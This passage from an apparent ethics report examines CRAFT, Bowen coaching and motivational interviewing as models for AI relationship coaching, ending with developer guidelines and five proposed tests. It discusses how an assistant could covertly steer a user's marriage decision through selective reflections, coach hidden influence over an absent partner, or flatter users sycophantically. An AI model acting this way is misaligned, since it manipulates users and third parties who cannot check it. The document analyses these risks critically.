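The exception is an addiction treatment called Community Reinforcement and Family Training, or CRAFT, for families of people who drink or use drugs heavily and refuse help. The therapist works only with the relative, usually a wife or mother, and tries to get that person into treatment through her. CRAFT grew out of an earlier treatment for drinkers, which is based on operant conditioning, the theory that people repeat what gets rewarded. Both treatments try to make sobriety more rewarding than drinking.

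Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2022), in *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, describe what Danish therapists taught relatives in six sessions. Each relative worked on:

- her own motivation to keep going;
- the early signs of domestic violence, with a safety plan;
- what sets off the drinking, and what the drinker gets from it and loses by it;
- how she may be keeping the drinking going without meaning to, and how to talk to him about it;
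- rewarding him, consistently and in small ways, when he is sober;
- withdrawing those rewards when he drinks and letting the natural consequences happen, while making plans to improve her own life;
- how and when to suggest treatment, with a place ready if he says yes.

The third item is called a functional analysis. In the older treatment the drinker does this himself. He might work out that he goes to the pub every day after work because his friends there laugh with him about his awful boss, and then look for other ways to get the same relief. In CRAFT his wife does the analysis from what she observes, and he may not know about it.

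*The Community Reinforcement Approach* (Meyers, Roozen and Smith, 2011) gives an example of the rewards. A husband likes his wife to watch television or play cards with him after dinner, when he has usually been drinking. The therapist first discusses the risk of violence. Then she might coach the wife to tell him at breakfast that she loves their evenings together but will join him only when he hasn't been drinking, because she wants to support his sobriety. If he starts to drink, she politely excuses herself and leaves the room. Meyers and colleagues add that some relatives may choose not to tell the drinker about the plan in advance.

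*The Community-Reinforcement Approach* (Miller, Meyers and Hiller-Sturmhöfel, 1999) describes the therapist preparing a drinker's relative for the next time the drinker may be open to an offer of help.

### What the trials found

In the best-known trial, published in 1999, William Miller, Robert Meyers and Scott Tonigan randomly assigned 130 relatives of problem drinkers to one of three kinds of counselling, each lasting up to 12 hours. One group got CRAFT. Another prepared for a Johnson Institute intervention, in which family and friends confront the drinker together at a planned meeting. The third got counselling that encouraged them to join Al-Anon, the mutual-help organisation for drinkers' families. The table compares the results with those of the Danish trial and a parallel study of drug users.

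| Study | What relatives received | Drinkers or drug users who entered treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 trial | CRAFT | 64% |
| 1999 trial | Johnson intervention | 30% |
| 1999 trial | Al-Anon counselling | 13% |
| Parallel drug study | CRAFT | 74% |
| Danish trial, at three months | CRAFT sessions | 29% |
| Danish trial, at three months | CRAFT book only | 15% |

The 1999 result is impressive, especially since the relatives who succeeded with CRAFT needed only four or five sessions on average. According to Psychiatric Times, nearly half of the relatives came from ethnic minorities and the rates did not differ by ethnicity. But the comparison slightly overstates CRAFT's advantage. Al-Anon teaches families to detach from the drinking and look after themselves, not to get the drinker into treatment. Most families in the Johnson group never held the confrontation, so that group's result reflects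 how unpleasant people find the idea more than what happens when they go through with it. Two of the three researchers were also closely involved in developing CRAFT.

Later results vary widely. *Community reinforcement and family training and rates of treatment entry* (2020), by Archer and colleagues, reviewed 14 studies covering 691 relatives. Treatment entry was highest in programmes that gave relatives the most support, with both individual and group sessions. In the five studies of gambling, only 12.5% to 23% of gamblers entered treatment.

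The Danish trial took place in 18 ordinary public clinics and found no statistically significant difference between sessions and book. By six months the figures had risen to 43% and 32%, but the difference was still not significant. The trial may have missed a real benefit, because only 60% of the relatives answered at three months and the researchers had roughly halved the usual number of sessions. A relative who gets CRAFT from an assistant would have something between a book and a therapist, and nobody knows which of the two its results would resemble.

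Entering treatment also does not guarantee getting better. *Clinicians’ experiences of delivering online Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT)* summarises the evidence on family programmes in general, which shows benefits for relatives' stress and coping but mixed results on whether the loved one drinks less.

### Whether CRAFT manipulates the drinker

Several features of CRAFT would look bad in a marriage without an alcohol problem. A wife studies what drives her husband, spends more or less time with him depending on how he behaves, and waits for a good moment to make her request, all on the advice of a professional he has never met. Meyers and colleagues insist that CRAFT does not pressure anyone into treatment and works "indirectly and gently". The Danish protocol, however, trains relatives to watch for violence partly because some of the new techniques are "intentionally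 designed to be experienced as negative" by the drinker.

In the breakfast version, the wife announces her terms and does not trick her husband. She says nothing false, and she believes he has every reason to want to drink less, so on Noggle's early account she is pushing his desires in the direction she thinks they should go. She does put pressure on him, though, which partly resembles Ana's approach E, where Ana is cold to Ben until he agrees.

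The two cases still differ. The wife has told her husband exactly what she will do and why, and he can have her company back the same evening by staying sober. Spending an evening with a drunk man is also usually unpleasant in itself. If she would leave the room even if it had no effect on his drinking, she is mainly setting a limit on how she spends her own time. Ana's only reason to avoid Ben at breakfast is to wear him down, so she would have no reason to do it if it had no effect on him.

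The unannounced version is harder to defend. The husband notices that sober evenings have become nicer and drunken ones lonelier, without knowing that his wife and her therapist arranged it. This is hidden influence, and it probably counts as manipulation on Klenk's account too, because conditioning is supposed to work whether or not the person sees a reason to change. A defender could say, with some justification, that the rewards are real and so teach the husband something true about how pleasant a sober life can be, but he would learn it just as well if she told him about the arrangement.

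CRAFT is defensible even where it is manipulative, for three reasons. The drinker benefits most if it works, and many drinkers would probably say so afterwards. The process ends with an open offer of treatment, which he can refuse. And the family has usually tried asking him directly, often for years.

A critic might answer that people always justify managing someone by saying it is for his own good. This criticism has some force because the drinker has no say in whether he has a problem. In the Danish trial, a relative could take part if she thought he had one, and the researchers had no contact with him. A controlling husband could describe his wife's two glasses of wine as an addiction. A therapist might catch this by asking him carefully about when and how much his wife drinks, but would be relying on his answers.

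Some evidence suggests that secrecy doesn't help anyway. *Potential factors affecting the impact of community reinforcement and family training* (Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the Danish data to compare drinkers who knew that their relative was in the programme with those who didn't. The odds of entering treatment were 2.29 times as high among those who knew (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 4.63). Some of the therapists already had the impression that openness worked better.

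This doesn't show that telling the drinker caused the difference. Couples who can talk about such things may do better whatever they try, and a relative who keeps quiet may be afraid or already planning to leave. The paper also gives two figures for how many had told the drinker, 57% in the text and 43% in a table, which is worrying because the result depends on who had told. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the method needs secrecy. A relative who keeps the plan to herself should therefore have some other reason, and fear of violence is a good one.

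Very little of this defence applies to Ana. Ben isn't ill, he has sensible reasons for not wanting his mother-in-law in the house, and if Ana succeeds, she and her mother will benefit most. An assistant that used CRAFT's methods for her would be following approach E with better timing. It would work out when Ben tends to say yes, have Ana reward him for softening and withdraw her warmth when he refused, and pick the moment to ask again.

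### Bowen's coaching

Bowen also coached individuals about relatives who weren't in the room, but with nearly the opposite aim. His clients worked on their own part in the family to become better "differentiated", meaning able to hold their own position under pressure while staying in close contact with people who disagreed. A client would go home, watch how arguments usually ran and what she contributed to them, get to know each relative separately, and decline to take sides when one complained about another. She would say what she thought and what she would do, and let the others make their own decisions.

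Bowen expected the family to change in response to the client's own change, usually after a period in which everyone tried to get her to go back to her old self. But in his terms, a client who worked on herself in order to change her husband had misunderstood the purpose.

If Ana had a coach of this kind, she might notice that she always brings up her mother when she is upset, just after her mother has phoned, and that Ben then refuses before she has finished. She might decide what she is prepared to do herself, such as spending three nights a week at her mother's, and tell him so. That would put some pressure on him, but it would be honest as long as she meant to go.

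People who work on themselves can still treat others unfairly, as Bowen's own history shows. He described preparing for a visit to his family by writing to several relatives with gossip about what others had been saying, to stir up the tensions he then planned to stay out of. He thought this helped everybody, but his relatives might reasonably have felt that he was experimenting on them. His coaching also has far less research behind it than CRAFT, so little is known about how often it works.

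It is still the better model for a question like Ana's, because it doesn't require anyone to assume that Ben is wrong. CRAFT starts from the judgement that the absent person has to change. That is reasonable when he is drinking himself to death, but in an ordinary disagreement, whether he has to change is what the couple are arguing about.

### What a counsellor has that an assistant lacks

Even in CRAFT, much of the absent person's protection comes from how therapists are trained and supervised. The therapists in the Danish trial were social workers, nurses and psychologists who had experience with drinkers and their families, and most had training in motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out people's own arguments for change. They took a three-day course with role-play and a refresher after six months. They recorded every session, and two of the researchers listened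 to a random sample and gave each therapist feedback on at least two recordings. Key therapists from every clinic met the research team monthly in the first year to discuss cases.

An assistant probably knows the theory as well as the counsellors do, since much of the literature on CRAFT is public. Its developer can also test it on thousands of invented families, which no clinic could do with a nurse, and can study real conversations in bulk. This partly substitutes for training, but it is a poor substitute for supervision, in which an experienced colleague hears about a particular client and can say that the counsellor has started to dislike the husband. BACP requires regular supervision from someone who isn't the counsellor's line manager, partly so that a second person can notice such things. Nobody does this when Ana talks to an assistant, unless a safety system flags the conversation.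 Asking a second AI model to review the advice might help, but it would read the same one-sided account.

A CRAFT therapist sees the relative again a week or so later, hears how the breakfast conversation went, and can change the plan if the husband was frightened or furious. Some assistants remember earlier chats, but they mostly respond only when the user comes back. Ana may not, especially if the advice went badly, and then nobody corrects it. BACP's rules require a counsellor whose work goes wrong to explain what happened and apologise to those affected, and she can lose her registration for serious failures.

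A counsellor can also suggest that Ben come next time. He may refuse, or the counsellor may decide it would be unwise because she is already seeing Ana, in which case she can refer them both to someone else. The offer itself does some good, because Ana then has to consider what he would say. CRAFT therapists don't usually meet the drinker either, but if the treatment works he soon has his own clinician, who will ask for his version. Ana could hand Ben the phone and let him type, as couples have done with ChatGPT's voice mode, but he would be joining a long-running conversation about him, with an assistant that had heard his wife's side first.

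## Directiveness and manipulation in motivational interviewing

Most of the therapists in the Danish CRAFT trial had trained in motivational interviewing. A counsellor who uses it asks questions, listens, and gets her client to say why he might want to change. She gives little advice and doesn't lie, threaten or argue. But she also steers him, and people in the field have disagreed for thirty years about whether this is manipulation. The dispute matters for relationship coaching because an assistant could use the method on Ana, if she were wondering whether to leave Ben, or teach her to use it on him.

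William Miller, one of the researchers behind the 1999 CRAFT trial, first described motivational interviewing in 1983 as a way of talking to problem drinkers, and later developed it with Stephen Rollnick. More than 2,000 controlled trials have since tested it, according to a 2025 review by Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller, *What's wrong with motivational interviewing?* Miller and Rollnick's 2002 textbook called the method both "client-centered" and "directive". Directiveness is how far a counsellor steers a client towards a particular outcome, and most of the debate about it is over whether counsellors can steer clients and still leave the decision to them.

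### How the method steers

Suppose Owen's doctor has sent him to a counsellor about his drinking. The counsellor asks what his weeks are like, and he tells her about his job, his eight-year-old daughter and the few beers he has most evenings. She asks if they could talk about the beers, and he agrees. She asks what, if anything, bothers him about them. "Not much," he says. "Everyone at work drinks more than I do. I'm a bit useless in the mornings, I suppose, and my daughter's started to notice." The counsellor says, "She's noticed." Owen says his daughter asked him last week why he is always tired, and he hated it. The counsellor asks how he would like the mornings to be, and he says he would like to be up before his daughter on Saturdays. After a while the counsellor sums up what he has said and asks what he might try first, and he decides to stop keeping beer in the house.

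*Ethical challenges in the Applications of Motivational Interviewing in HIV Care* (Black and Forsberg, 2020) describes Miller and Rollnick's four processes of motivational interviewing as engaging (building a working relationship), focusing (choosing what to talk about), evoking (drawing out the client's own reasons for change) and planning. The processes overlap, and a counsellor may go back to an earlier one if the client isn't ready.

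Most of the steering happens during evoking. Owen's answer contained both change talk (a client's reasons for changing) and sustain talk (his reasons for carrying on). The counsellor could have replied, "So you drink less than your colleagues." That would have been just as accurate, and Owen would probably have talked about his colleagues next. She chose to mention his daughter instead, and she also chose what to put in the summary. Gates, Phythian and Britt (2026) point out in *From Persuasion to Partnership*, a review of the method's use by vets, that even the order can matter. A counsellor who always mentions the reasons for and against in the same order may shift a client's attention without either of them realising.

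She avoids arguing because people who hear an argument for change tend to defend what they are doing. Miller and Rose, in *Toward a Theory of Motivational Interviewing* (2009), describe an experiment in which the same counsellors gave drinkers feedback in two styles. Clients who got motivational interviewing showed about twice as much change talk and half as much resistance as clients whose counsellors tried to persuade them and confronted their objections.

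What clients say also predicts what they do. In one analysis of drug treatment, clients whose stated commitment to stopping grew stronger during the session were more likely to stay off drugs over the next year. However, Miller and Rose doubt that saying the words causes the change, since they think chanting "I will change" a hundred times is unlikely to change anyone. The words may instead be a sign that the client is privately reaching a decision. If so, a counsellor who gets Owen to talk about his daughter may have less power over him than the transcript suggests.

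Three trials have compared full motivational interviewing with equally warm counselling that did not try to draw out change talk. Forsberg and colleagues report that clients changed significantly more with the full method in one trial and faster in another, while the third found no difference after eight weeks. Steering clients towards change talk therefore probably helps them change, though not reliably.

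### Rogers and the non-directive ideal

Miller built motivational interviewing on the work of Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy. Rogers called his approach "non-directive therapy" in a 1946 address, *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, and he rejected steering a client's self-exploration in any particular direction. Miller (2014) explains in *Celebrating Carl Rogers* that a counsellor in Rogers's tradition responds with the same attention and empathy whatever the client says, whereas a motivational interviewer listens for particular kinds of speech and works towards a goal.

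Rogers may not have lived up to his own ideal. His student Charles Truax had five psychotherapists, unaware of his hypothesis, rate what the client said and how Rogers responded in 20 recorded sessions. Truax reported in 1966 that Rogers was more likely to show empathy and acceptance after some kinds of statement than after others, and that the kinds he responded to warmly were much more likely to increase as the session went on. Miller (2012), in *MI and Psychotherapy*, concludes that Rogers seems to have rewarded statements that favoured change and a better view of oneself, which is "definitely not how Rogers understood his work".

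The study was small and covered only one therapist, and clients who were getting better would probably have said more hopeful things anyway. But the finding is a useful warning for developers, since a counsellor who sincerely tries not to steer clients may still steer them. Telling an assistant to be neutral doesn't make it neutral, so someone would have to check what it responds to.

### Miller, Withers and the charge of manipulation

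*Motivational Interviewing* (Miller, 1994) began the first published exchange about the ethics of the method. Miller wrote that the problem of motivation typically arises when a therapist thinks someone needs to change and that person doesn't agree. The therapist's options range from doing nothing to coercion, and he presented motivational interviewing as a middle way that shows people how a problem behaviour conflicts with something they value more.

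Miller thought that calling the method "manipulative" combined a description with a moral judgement, and he separated out three things the description might mean:

- the method is effective at changing behaviour;
- it changes people who did not ask to change;
- it may work in ways that they don't immediately notice.

The first can't be an objection on its own, because it is true of any treatment that works. The second is more serious, though it also applies to a doctor who tells a patient, unasked, that his blood pressure is too high. The third is the most worrying, because it is close to the idea that manipulation is hidden influence. Owen knows that the counsellor wants to talk about his drinking, but he probably doesn't notice that she singled out his mention of his daughter from everything he said.

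Withers (1995), in *Motivational Interviewing: A Special Ethical Dilemma?*, questioned whether any of this was special to motivational interviewing. She considered the method alongside psychological therapy in general, and suggested distinguishing a therapist's goals from the means of reaching them. Miller (1995), in *The ethics of motivational interviewing revisited*, answered that it is hard to judge a method apart from its goals and context. He also thought a better understanding of how motivational interviewing works would help settle the question.

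Withers's distinction is more useful than Miller's reply suggests, because some means are open to criticism whatever their goal. If the counsellor had invented a study about drinkers' daughters, she would have deceived Owen even if the lie saved his life. Miller is right that the overall verdict depends on the goal, since most people would accept the counsellor's questions when they are meant to help Owen drink less but object to the same questions from a brewery. Selective questions may be objectionable in the same way as the invented study, though much less so. That depends on how they affect a person's thinking, and Miller was right that more research on the mechanism would help.

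### The dispute about equipoise

Equipoise is a counsellor's decision not to steer a client's choice. At a 2010 conference in Stockholm, a panel discussed whether motivational interviewing in equipoise was a contradiction in terms. The speakers published their papers in 2012.

Miller held that motivational interviewing needs a direction, so a counsellor in equipoise is doing something else. Rosengren (2012), in *Splitting Hairs or Parsing Concepts, Fuzzy Thinking or Fuzzy Categories*, disagreed, as did the other panellists. He pointed out that no official definition had ever required the counsellor to have a particular behaviour in mind. She could aim to help the client stop being torn without minding which way he went. Rosengren also thought the method might be a matter of degree, like a diagnosis of depression, which requires a certain number of symptoms but no particular set of them. Both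 men wanted counsellors to have what Miller called equanimity, a calm and patient manner. This differs from equipoise because a counsellor can be calm while steering someone.

Whether to use the name "motivational interviewing" (MI) matters mainly to trainers and to researchers who need to know what they are testing. In *Comments on "MI in Equipoise"*, Miller (2012) answered "Yes" to the question of whether MI in equipoise was an oxymoron or a new frontier. He then made the more important point that counsellors clearly can influence which way a client goes, so they should decide consciously whether to do it. He thought many never consider this. He observed that salespeople influence decisions all the time without worrying about it, that therapists also influence decisions, and that people are more uncomfortable with this when the client doesn't know it is happening.

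Miller also asked how a counsellor who wants to avoid steering could tell whether she had succeeded. A client who never decides isn't proof that she has. To avoid steering, counsellors usually use a decisional balance, exploring the reasons for and against a change equally thoroughly. In *MI and Psychotherapy*, Miller reviews the few studies of whether this helps people change, and the results are discouraging. Among 659 problem drinkers who had cut down, those who said they did so after weighing the pros and cons had more than twice the risk of relapse. In a trial with 86 university staff and students, a decisional balance on its own did not increase exercise. In a drinking trial, neither a spoken nor a written version did better than nothing.

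Miller concludes that counsellors should use the technique only for choices they don't want to influence. His examples include whether to have children, change jobs, or "enter into or stay in a marriage".

His evidence also suggests that equipoise is not entirely neutral. If exploring both sides equally tends to leave people where they are, then a balanced counsellor makes an unhappy wife slightly more likely to stay. The evidence for this is weak, because drinkers who needed to weigh the pros and cons may have been less determined to begin with, and none of the studies was about marriage. Still, a counsellor can try to treat the reasons for staying and leaving equally, but can't expect to make the two outcomes equally likely.

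### Whether selective questions distort a decision

Isra Black, a lawyer, and Lisa Forsberg, an ethicist, have made the most detailed case that motivational interviewing can be manipulative. Its defenders often say that its "spirit" prevents abuse. In the textbook version that Black and Forsberg discuss, this spirit includes acceptance, which involves respecting the client's autonomy, and compassion, which means pursuing the client's welfare. They argue that neither is enough to show which goals a counsellor may steer the client towards.

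If respect for autonomy means that a counsellor may promote anything the client wants, it allows too much. A bookmaker could use motivational interviewing to encourage a thrill-seeker who wants to bet to place bets he will probably lose. This standard is also too strict, because it would rule out some steering that Black and Forsberg think is permissible, such as steering a client with HIV towards telling a sexual partner who is at risk, even if the client would prefer not to.

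Compassion would rule out the bookmaker, who is after money. But a compassionate counsellor can be wrong about what is good for someone. Black and Forsberg imagine a cancer doctor who sincerely believes that a patient should have another round of chemotherapy, even though much about the patient's situation counts against it. Combining compassion with respect for autonomy doesn't help when the two conflict. If the doctor is right about the chemotherapy but the patient has clearly refused it, compassion favours steering her towards it and respect for autonomy opposes doing so.

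Black and Forsberg also suggest that a counsellor who reinforces *any* statement in favour of a change may influence the client, whether or not the statement reflects something he cares about deeply. Black and Helgason (2018) explain in *Using motivational interviewing to facilitate death talk in end-of-life care* that a counsellor who draws out talk on one side plays down reasons on the other that may be good, so the client may decide without having considered the matter properly.

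None of them wants counsellors to give up the method. Black and Forsberg accept that it may be better than the alternatives, including leaving each practitioner to improvise. They also accept that some risk of manipulation is worth taking when the benefit is large. They want people to discuss that trade-off openly instead of assuming the method is safe.

Forsberg, the critic, and Miller, the founder, then wrote the 2025 review with Lars Forsberg. It covers complaints about the method's theory and definition, and they planned to address ethical criticisms in a separate article. But they agree that counsellors influence the balance of change talk and sustain talk, and that this balance predicts what clients do. They also report that most studies and clinics have made little or no use of the available tools for checking what counsellors say. This makes it hard to know how often selective questions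 distort clients' decisions.

### The defence from the client's own values

Miller and Rollnick answered the charge of manipulation in 2012, writing that the method can't work unless a change is "in some way consistent with the client's own goals or values". If that is true, a counsellor can't talk Owen into anything he doesn't, at some level, already want.

Some evidence supports this. The method often fails, even with skilled counsellors. In the drug treatment study, therapists followed a manual that required them to finish with a plan for change. Among the clients who did badly, commitment rose during the session, then dropped back to nothing when the therapist asked for the plan. These clients had said encouraging things but still didn't go along with the plan.

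But as Black and Helgason point out, the failures show only that the method doesn't manipulate everyone. It may still have manipulated some of the people who did change. To find out, researchers would need to know what clients valued before the conversation started, and they usually don't.

The words "in some way" are a bigger weakness in the defence, because people have many values and nearly any change is consistent with one of them. Suppose Ana gets Ben to talk about her mother moving in, and he has four reasons that matter to him.

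| Ben's reason | Weight he would give it after thinking it over | Weight after a one-sided conversation |
|---|---|---|
| For: duty to family | 4 | 4 |
| For: Ana's worry | 3 | 3 |
| Against: a quiet house | 5 | 2.5 |
| Against: a room to himself | 4 | 2 |
| Result | No, by 9 to 7 | Yes, by 7 to 4.5 |

Every reason in the table is Ben's own, nobody has lied to him, and saying yes fits two things he values. It is still the wrong answer by his own standards, because the conversation made half of his reasons seem less important than they are. Jack did much the same to Jill when he brought up her job. A change would have to fit Ben's values as a whole to rule out manipulation, and the method does not guarantee that.

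A better defence covers fewer cases. Someone who drinks too much may already give the next drink far more weight than it deserves, so a counsellor who dwells on his daughter could be correcting a distortion instead of creating one. That is plausible for Owen, and it explains why the method seemed so harmless in the field where it began. But the defence requires an independent reason to think the person's present view is lopsided, and Ana's only reason to think so of Ben is that he disagrees with her.

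### When Ana is wondering whether to leave

Chatbots already use parts of motivational interviewing. *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot* used GPT-4 to write reflections, which are replies that show understanding while guiding the conversation. Steering someone towards quitting smoking is fairly uncontroversial, but an outsider usually can't say which choice about a marriage is better without knowing what the person wants.

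Suppose Ana tells an assistant, "I'm worn out by the arguing, but he drives my mother to all her appointments, and I can't picture the house without him." If the assistant replied, "The arguing is wearing you out," she would probably say more about the arguing. If it replied, "You can't picture the house without him," she would probably say more about what she would miss. Both replies are accurate and sympathetic. But twenty replies of the first kind could bring her close to leaving him, and twenty of the second could bring her close to staying, without the assistant ever giving her advice. A developer that checked only for advice such as "you should leave him" would find nothing wrong with either conversation.

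Reflections can also affect how Ana sees herself. In *Motivational interviewing and the reframing of identity*, Maagaard and Nielsen (2025) study first meetings between therapists and people with alcohol problems and discuss the ethics of the therapist's role in reframing a client's identity. If an assistant keeps describing Ana as someone who always puts other people first, she may start to remember her marriage that way.

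Equipoise is the right starting point here, for reasons that go beyond Miller's. The assistant has heard one side, the decision is hard to reverse, and Ana has to live with the result. Equipoise takes more than following her lead. If she arrives angry and the assistant reflects whatever she says, it will mostly reflect complaints, and she will complain more. An assistant in equipoise would have to ask what is good about the marriage even when she hasn't mentioned it, and what is bad about it when she arrives feeling guilty and determined to stay.

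Black and Helgason discuss a closely related case, in which a counsellor must decide whether to steer dying patients towards telling their families. They think neutrality is preferable in principle, since a patient may have good reasons for silence, such as estrangement. But they also think neutrality is harder to maintain than steering, and that a slip from it matters more. A counsellor who promises neutrality and then steers by accident has also wronged the patient. They conclude that steering may be acceptable if the counsellor explains her aims and methods and the patient agrees.

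This argument is weaker for assistants. It depends on how long people take to learn the skill, which may be years, whereas a developer can run the same conversation many times and measure whether the assistant's questions favor one outcome. But the research on sycophancy suggests that many assistants would currently fail this test, and those that do shouldn't claim to be neutral.

A counsellor in equipoise can still ask Ana what she promised Ben and what a separation would mean for any children. Both bear on her decision, so a conversation that left them out would not be balanced. William Doherty would object that neutrality about a marriage treats a promise like a job or a flat, and he would be right about counsellors who ask only how the client feels.

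But equipoise has limits. If Ben had threatened to kill Ana, an assistant would badly misrepresent her situation by listing the threat alongside the arguing as a disadvantage of staying. Similarly, Black and Forsberg think that exploring the pros and cons of not telling a partner at risk about one's HIV would make silence look like a legitimate choice. They generally recommend neutrality about telling relatives who are not at risk. The same reasoning suggests that an assistant may take a side when someone faces serious harm, while leaving Ana to judge how and when she can safely act.

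It also doesn't apply once Ana has made up her mind. If she has decided to leave and wants help finding a flat, going over the advantages of staying would press her to reconsider. Reconciling after an ordinary quarrel also needs less neutrality, because nudging her to ring Ben and hear his side commits her to very little.

Equipoise also doesn't require the assistant to withhold its opinion if Ana asks for it. Gates and colleagues say that a vet whose preference differs from the client's should either follow the client's lead, if the animal's welfare allows, or be open about the difference. An assistant could tell Ana that it thinks the marriage sounds worth another try, but that it has heard only her account. She can disagree with that opinion more easily than with one expressed only through the assistant's choice of questions.

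### When Ana wants to use the method on Ben

Now suppose Ana has read that questions work better than arguments, and she asks the assistant to teach her motivational interviewing so that Ben will agree to have her mother live with them. The assistant suggests she ask Ben what might be good about the arrangement. Ben admits that he would worry less about her mother falling. Ana reflects this back, asks him to say more, and doesn't respond to his remark about noise. After a few such evenings, he says perhaps they should try it.

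This is gentler than guilt, lies or coldness, and Ben supplied every argument himself. But Miller and Rollnick say compassion rules out using the method "in pursuit of self-interest". They also wrote that it would be unethical to use it to sell a product, fill beds in a private clinic, or get people to consent to research. Ana wants her mother in the house and will benefit if Ben gives in, so on a plain reading the rule forbids what she is doing.

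Ben has also said no twice, which matters because Miller designed the method for people who are ambivalent. He writes that with those who see no need to change, the therapist's task is to raise doubts and "create some ambivalence". With Ben, that would only make him less sure of a reasonable decision. Gates and colleagues make a similar point about a pet owner who turns down a treatment because of the cost. She isn't ambivalent, and a vet who treats her refusal as a lack of motivation misunderstands and disrespects her.

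Vets also resemble Ana in asking one person to bear a burden for another's benefit. Gates and colleagues say that a vet should openly acknowledge what she is asking of the owner, and not treat the owner's hesitation as something to overcome. Ana's mother would get most of the benefit, while Ben would lose his quiet house. A conversation designed to skip that loss does the opposite of what Gates and colleagues recommend.

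### The objection that every partner has a stake

The obvious objection is that a rule against self-interest makes no sense between people who live together. If Ben smoked and had said for years that he wanted to stop, Ana would have plenty to gain from helping him, because the house would smell better, they would have more money, and she would be less likely to be widowed. If having a stake disqualified her, no wife could draw out her husband's reasons for quitting, and only people who cared less about him could try.

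Counsellors have a stake in the outcome too. Gates and colleagues note that some vets earn more when their clients spend more. Forsberg and colleagues list published work applying motivational interviewing to negotiation and management, where the person asking the questions nearly always wants something. So the field doesn't seem to treat having a stake as an automatic reason not to use the method.

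The objection succeeds against the strictest reading of the rule. But the rule forbids using the method *in pursuit of* self-interest, so Ana can benefit from the change without breaking the rule, as long as her own benefit isn't her aim. One way for her to check is to ask what she would do if Ben's answers convinced her that the change would be bad for him. It is hard to imagine such an answer about smoking, and if he had one, she would presumably want to hear it. He may well have one about her mother, and Ana has been learning how not to dwell on it.

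Checking Ana's motives isn't enough, for the reason Black and Forsberg give about the cancer doctor. She could sincerely believe that Ben would be happier in a fuller house. People easily believe that what they want is good for their family, and a husband who wants his wife to give up her job can believe it just as sincerely. It therefore also matters whose decision it is. Giving up smoking is mainly Ben's decision, and he has said he wants to do it, so Ana can reasonably help him. Who lives in the house is a decision for both of them, so when she acts as his counsellor, she is arguing for her side while appearing only to listen.

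Ben knows what Ana wants, so she is less deceptive than a counsellor with a hidden goal. But he doesn't know that she is choosing which of his remarks to take up, and he might well talk to her differently if he did.

The rule forbids teaching Ana to use selective questions to reverse Ben's refusal, but it is no reason to keep the listening skills from her. Open questions, careful reflections and fair summaries would help most couples, and they steer the conversation only when she uses them to favor one side.

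Ana might not be good at the steering anyway. Gates and colleagues describe a Swedish programme that gave 38 vets six months of training, including 36 hours of workshops and feedback on their recordings. Only 29% of the vets reached moderate competence. Miller and Rose report that people who attended a short workshop believed their skills had improved a lot, but recordings showed little change. Ana might also push Ben. *Self-determination theory in health care and its relations to motivational interviewing* warns that practitioners who try to control patients into producing more change talk will probably get worse results. If Ana spent an evening asking Ben about the benefits of living with his mother-in-law, he would probably feel managed.

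She could use the same skills more fairly by telling him that she still wants her mother to move in, and then asking what that would be like for him. She would need to follow up his remark about noise as carefully as his worry about a fall, and he might end up surer of his refusal.

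## Proposed boundaries for AI relationship coaching

AI developers publish guidelines for how their assistants should behave, and the European Union bans some kinds of manipulative AI. These rules mostly protect the user and do less for people like Ben, whom the user wants to influence.

### What the existing rules cover

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) includes a default rule that Claude should never psychologically manipulate users against their own interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. A company that builds an app on Claude can't switch this rule off. Claude should also "basically never" lie to or actively deceive anyone it is interacting with. Neither rule covers Ben when Claude drafts a text for Ana to send him, because he isn't a user and Claude isn't interacting with him.

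Anthropic's principles on avoiding harm protect him less. Claude shouldn't assist someone who has clearly shown that they intend to harm others. Anthropic also wants it to be careful about helping with things that are "legal but moderately harmful to third parties or society". A guilt trip about Ben's father could fit that description, so Claude would have to judge whether to write one.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. This commitment is broader than Anthropic's rule about users and could include what Ana does to Ben. But the same passage is about humanity keeping control of AI and about civic life, so OpenAI was probably thinking of propaganda rather than marriages.

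OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026. The red lines, including this one, did not change, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should now consider foreseeable consequences, follow relevant social norms, and attend to the circumstances of "those affected". That group certainly includes Ben. However, users and developers can change most of the rules, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Models should approach questions objectively unless someone asks them to take a side, so a company could apparently build a coaching app that always takes the user's side.

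Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The person harmed doesn't have to be the user. But the Act puts no obligations on people like Ana who use AI for purely personal purposes, and it is unclear whether an assistant "deploys" a technique when it drafts a message and she decides to send it. Having to live with a mother-in-law would also rarely count as significant harm. The ban is more likely to affect a company that sells scripts for pressuring ex-partners than a general assistant that writes one manipulative message.

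Anthropic and OpenAI both admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe.

### Five tests

The five tests below are a new proposal. No developer or regulator has adopted them, and nobody has tried them on real conversations. They are meant for requests where the user wants to influence someone about something that matters, so a thank-you note doesn't need them.

- Reasons: does the message work through true and relevant reasons, and feelings that fit the situation?
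- Openness: would it still work if the third party knew how the user had come up with it?
- Refusal: can the third party say no without paying a cost that the user has created?
- Stake and power: what does the user stand to gain, whose decision is it, and who has the upper hand?
- Account: how one-sided is the story the assistant has heard?

The reasons test comes mainly from Noggle's early version of the trickery account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar standard that the political theorist Keith Dowding proposed for persuasion in a democracy. Under it, people should not appeal to reasons they don't accept or emotions they don't share. Taken literally, this is too strict for a family. If Ben loves his garden, Ana can mention that her mother is good with plants even if gardens bore Ana, as long as she thinks it is a good reason for Ben. Appeals to strong feelings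 can pass the test too. Graphic pictures of what happens when people text while driving aren't obviously manipulative, even if they tell drivers nothing new.

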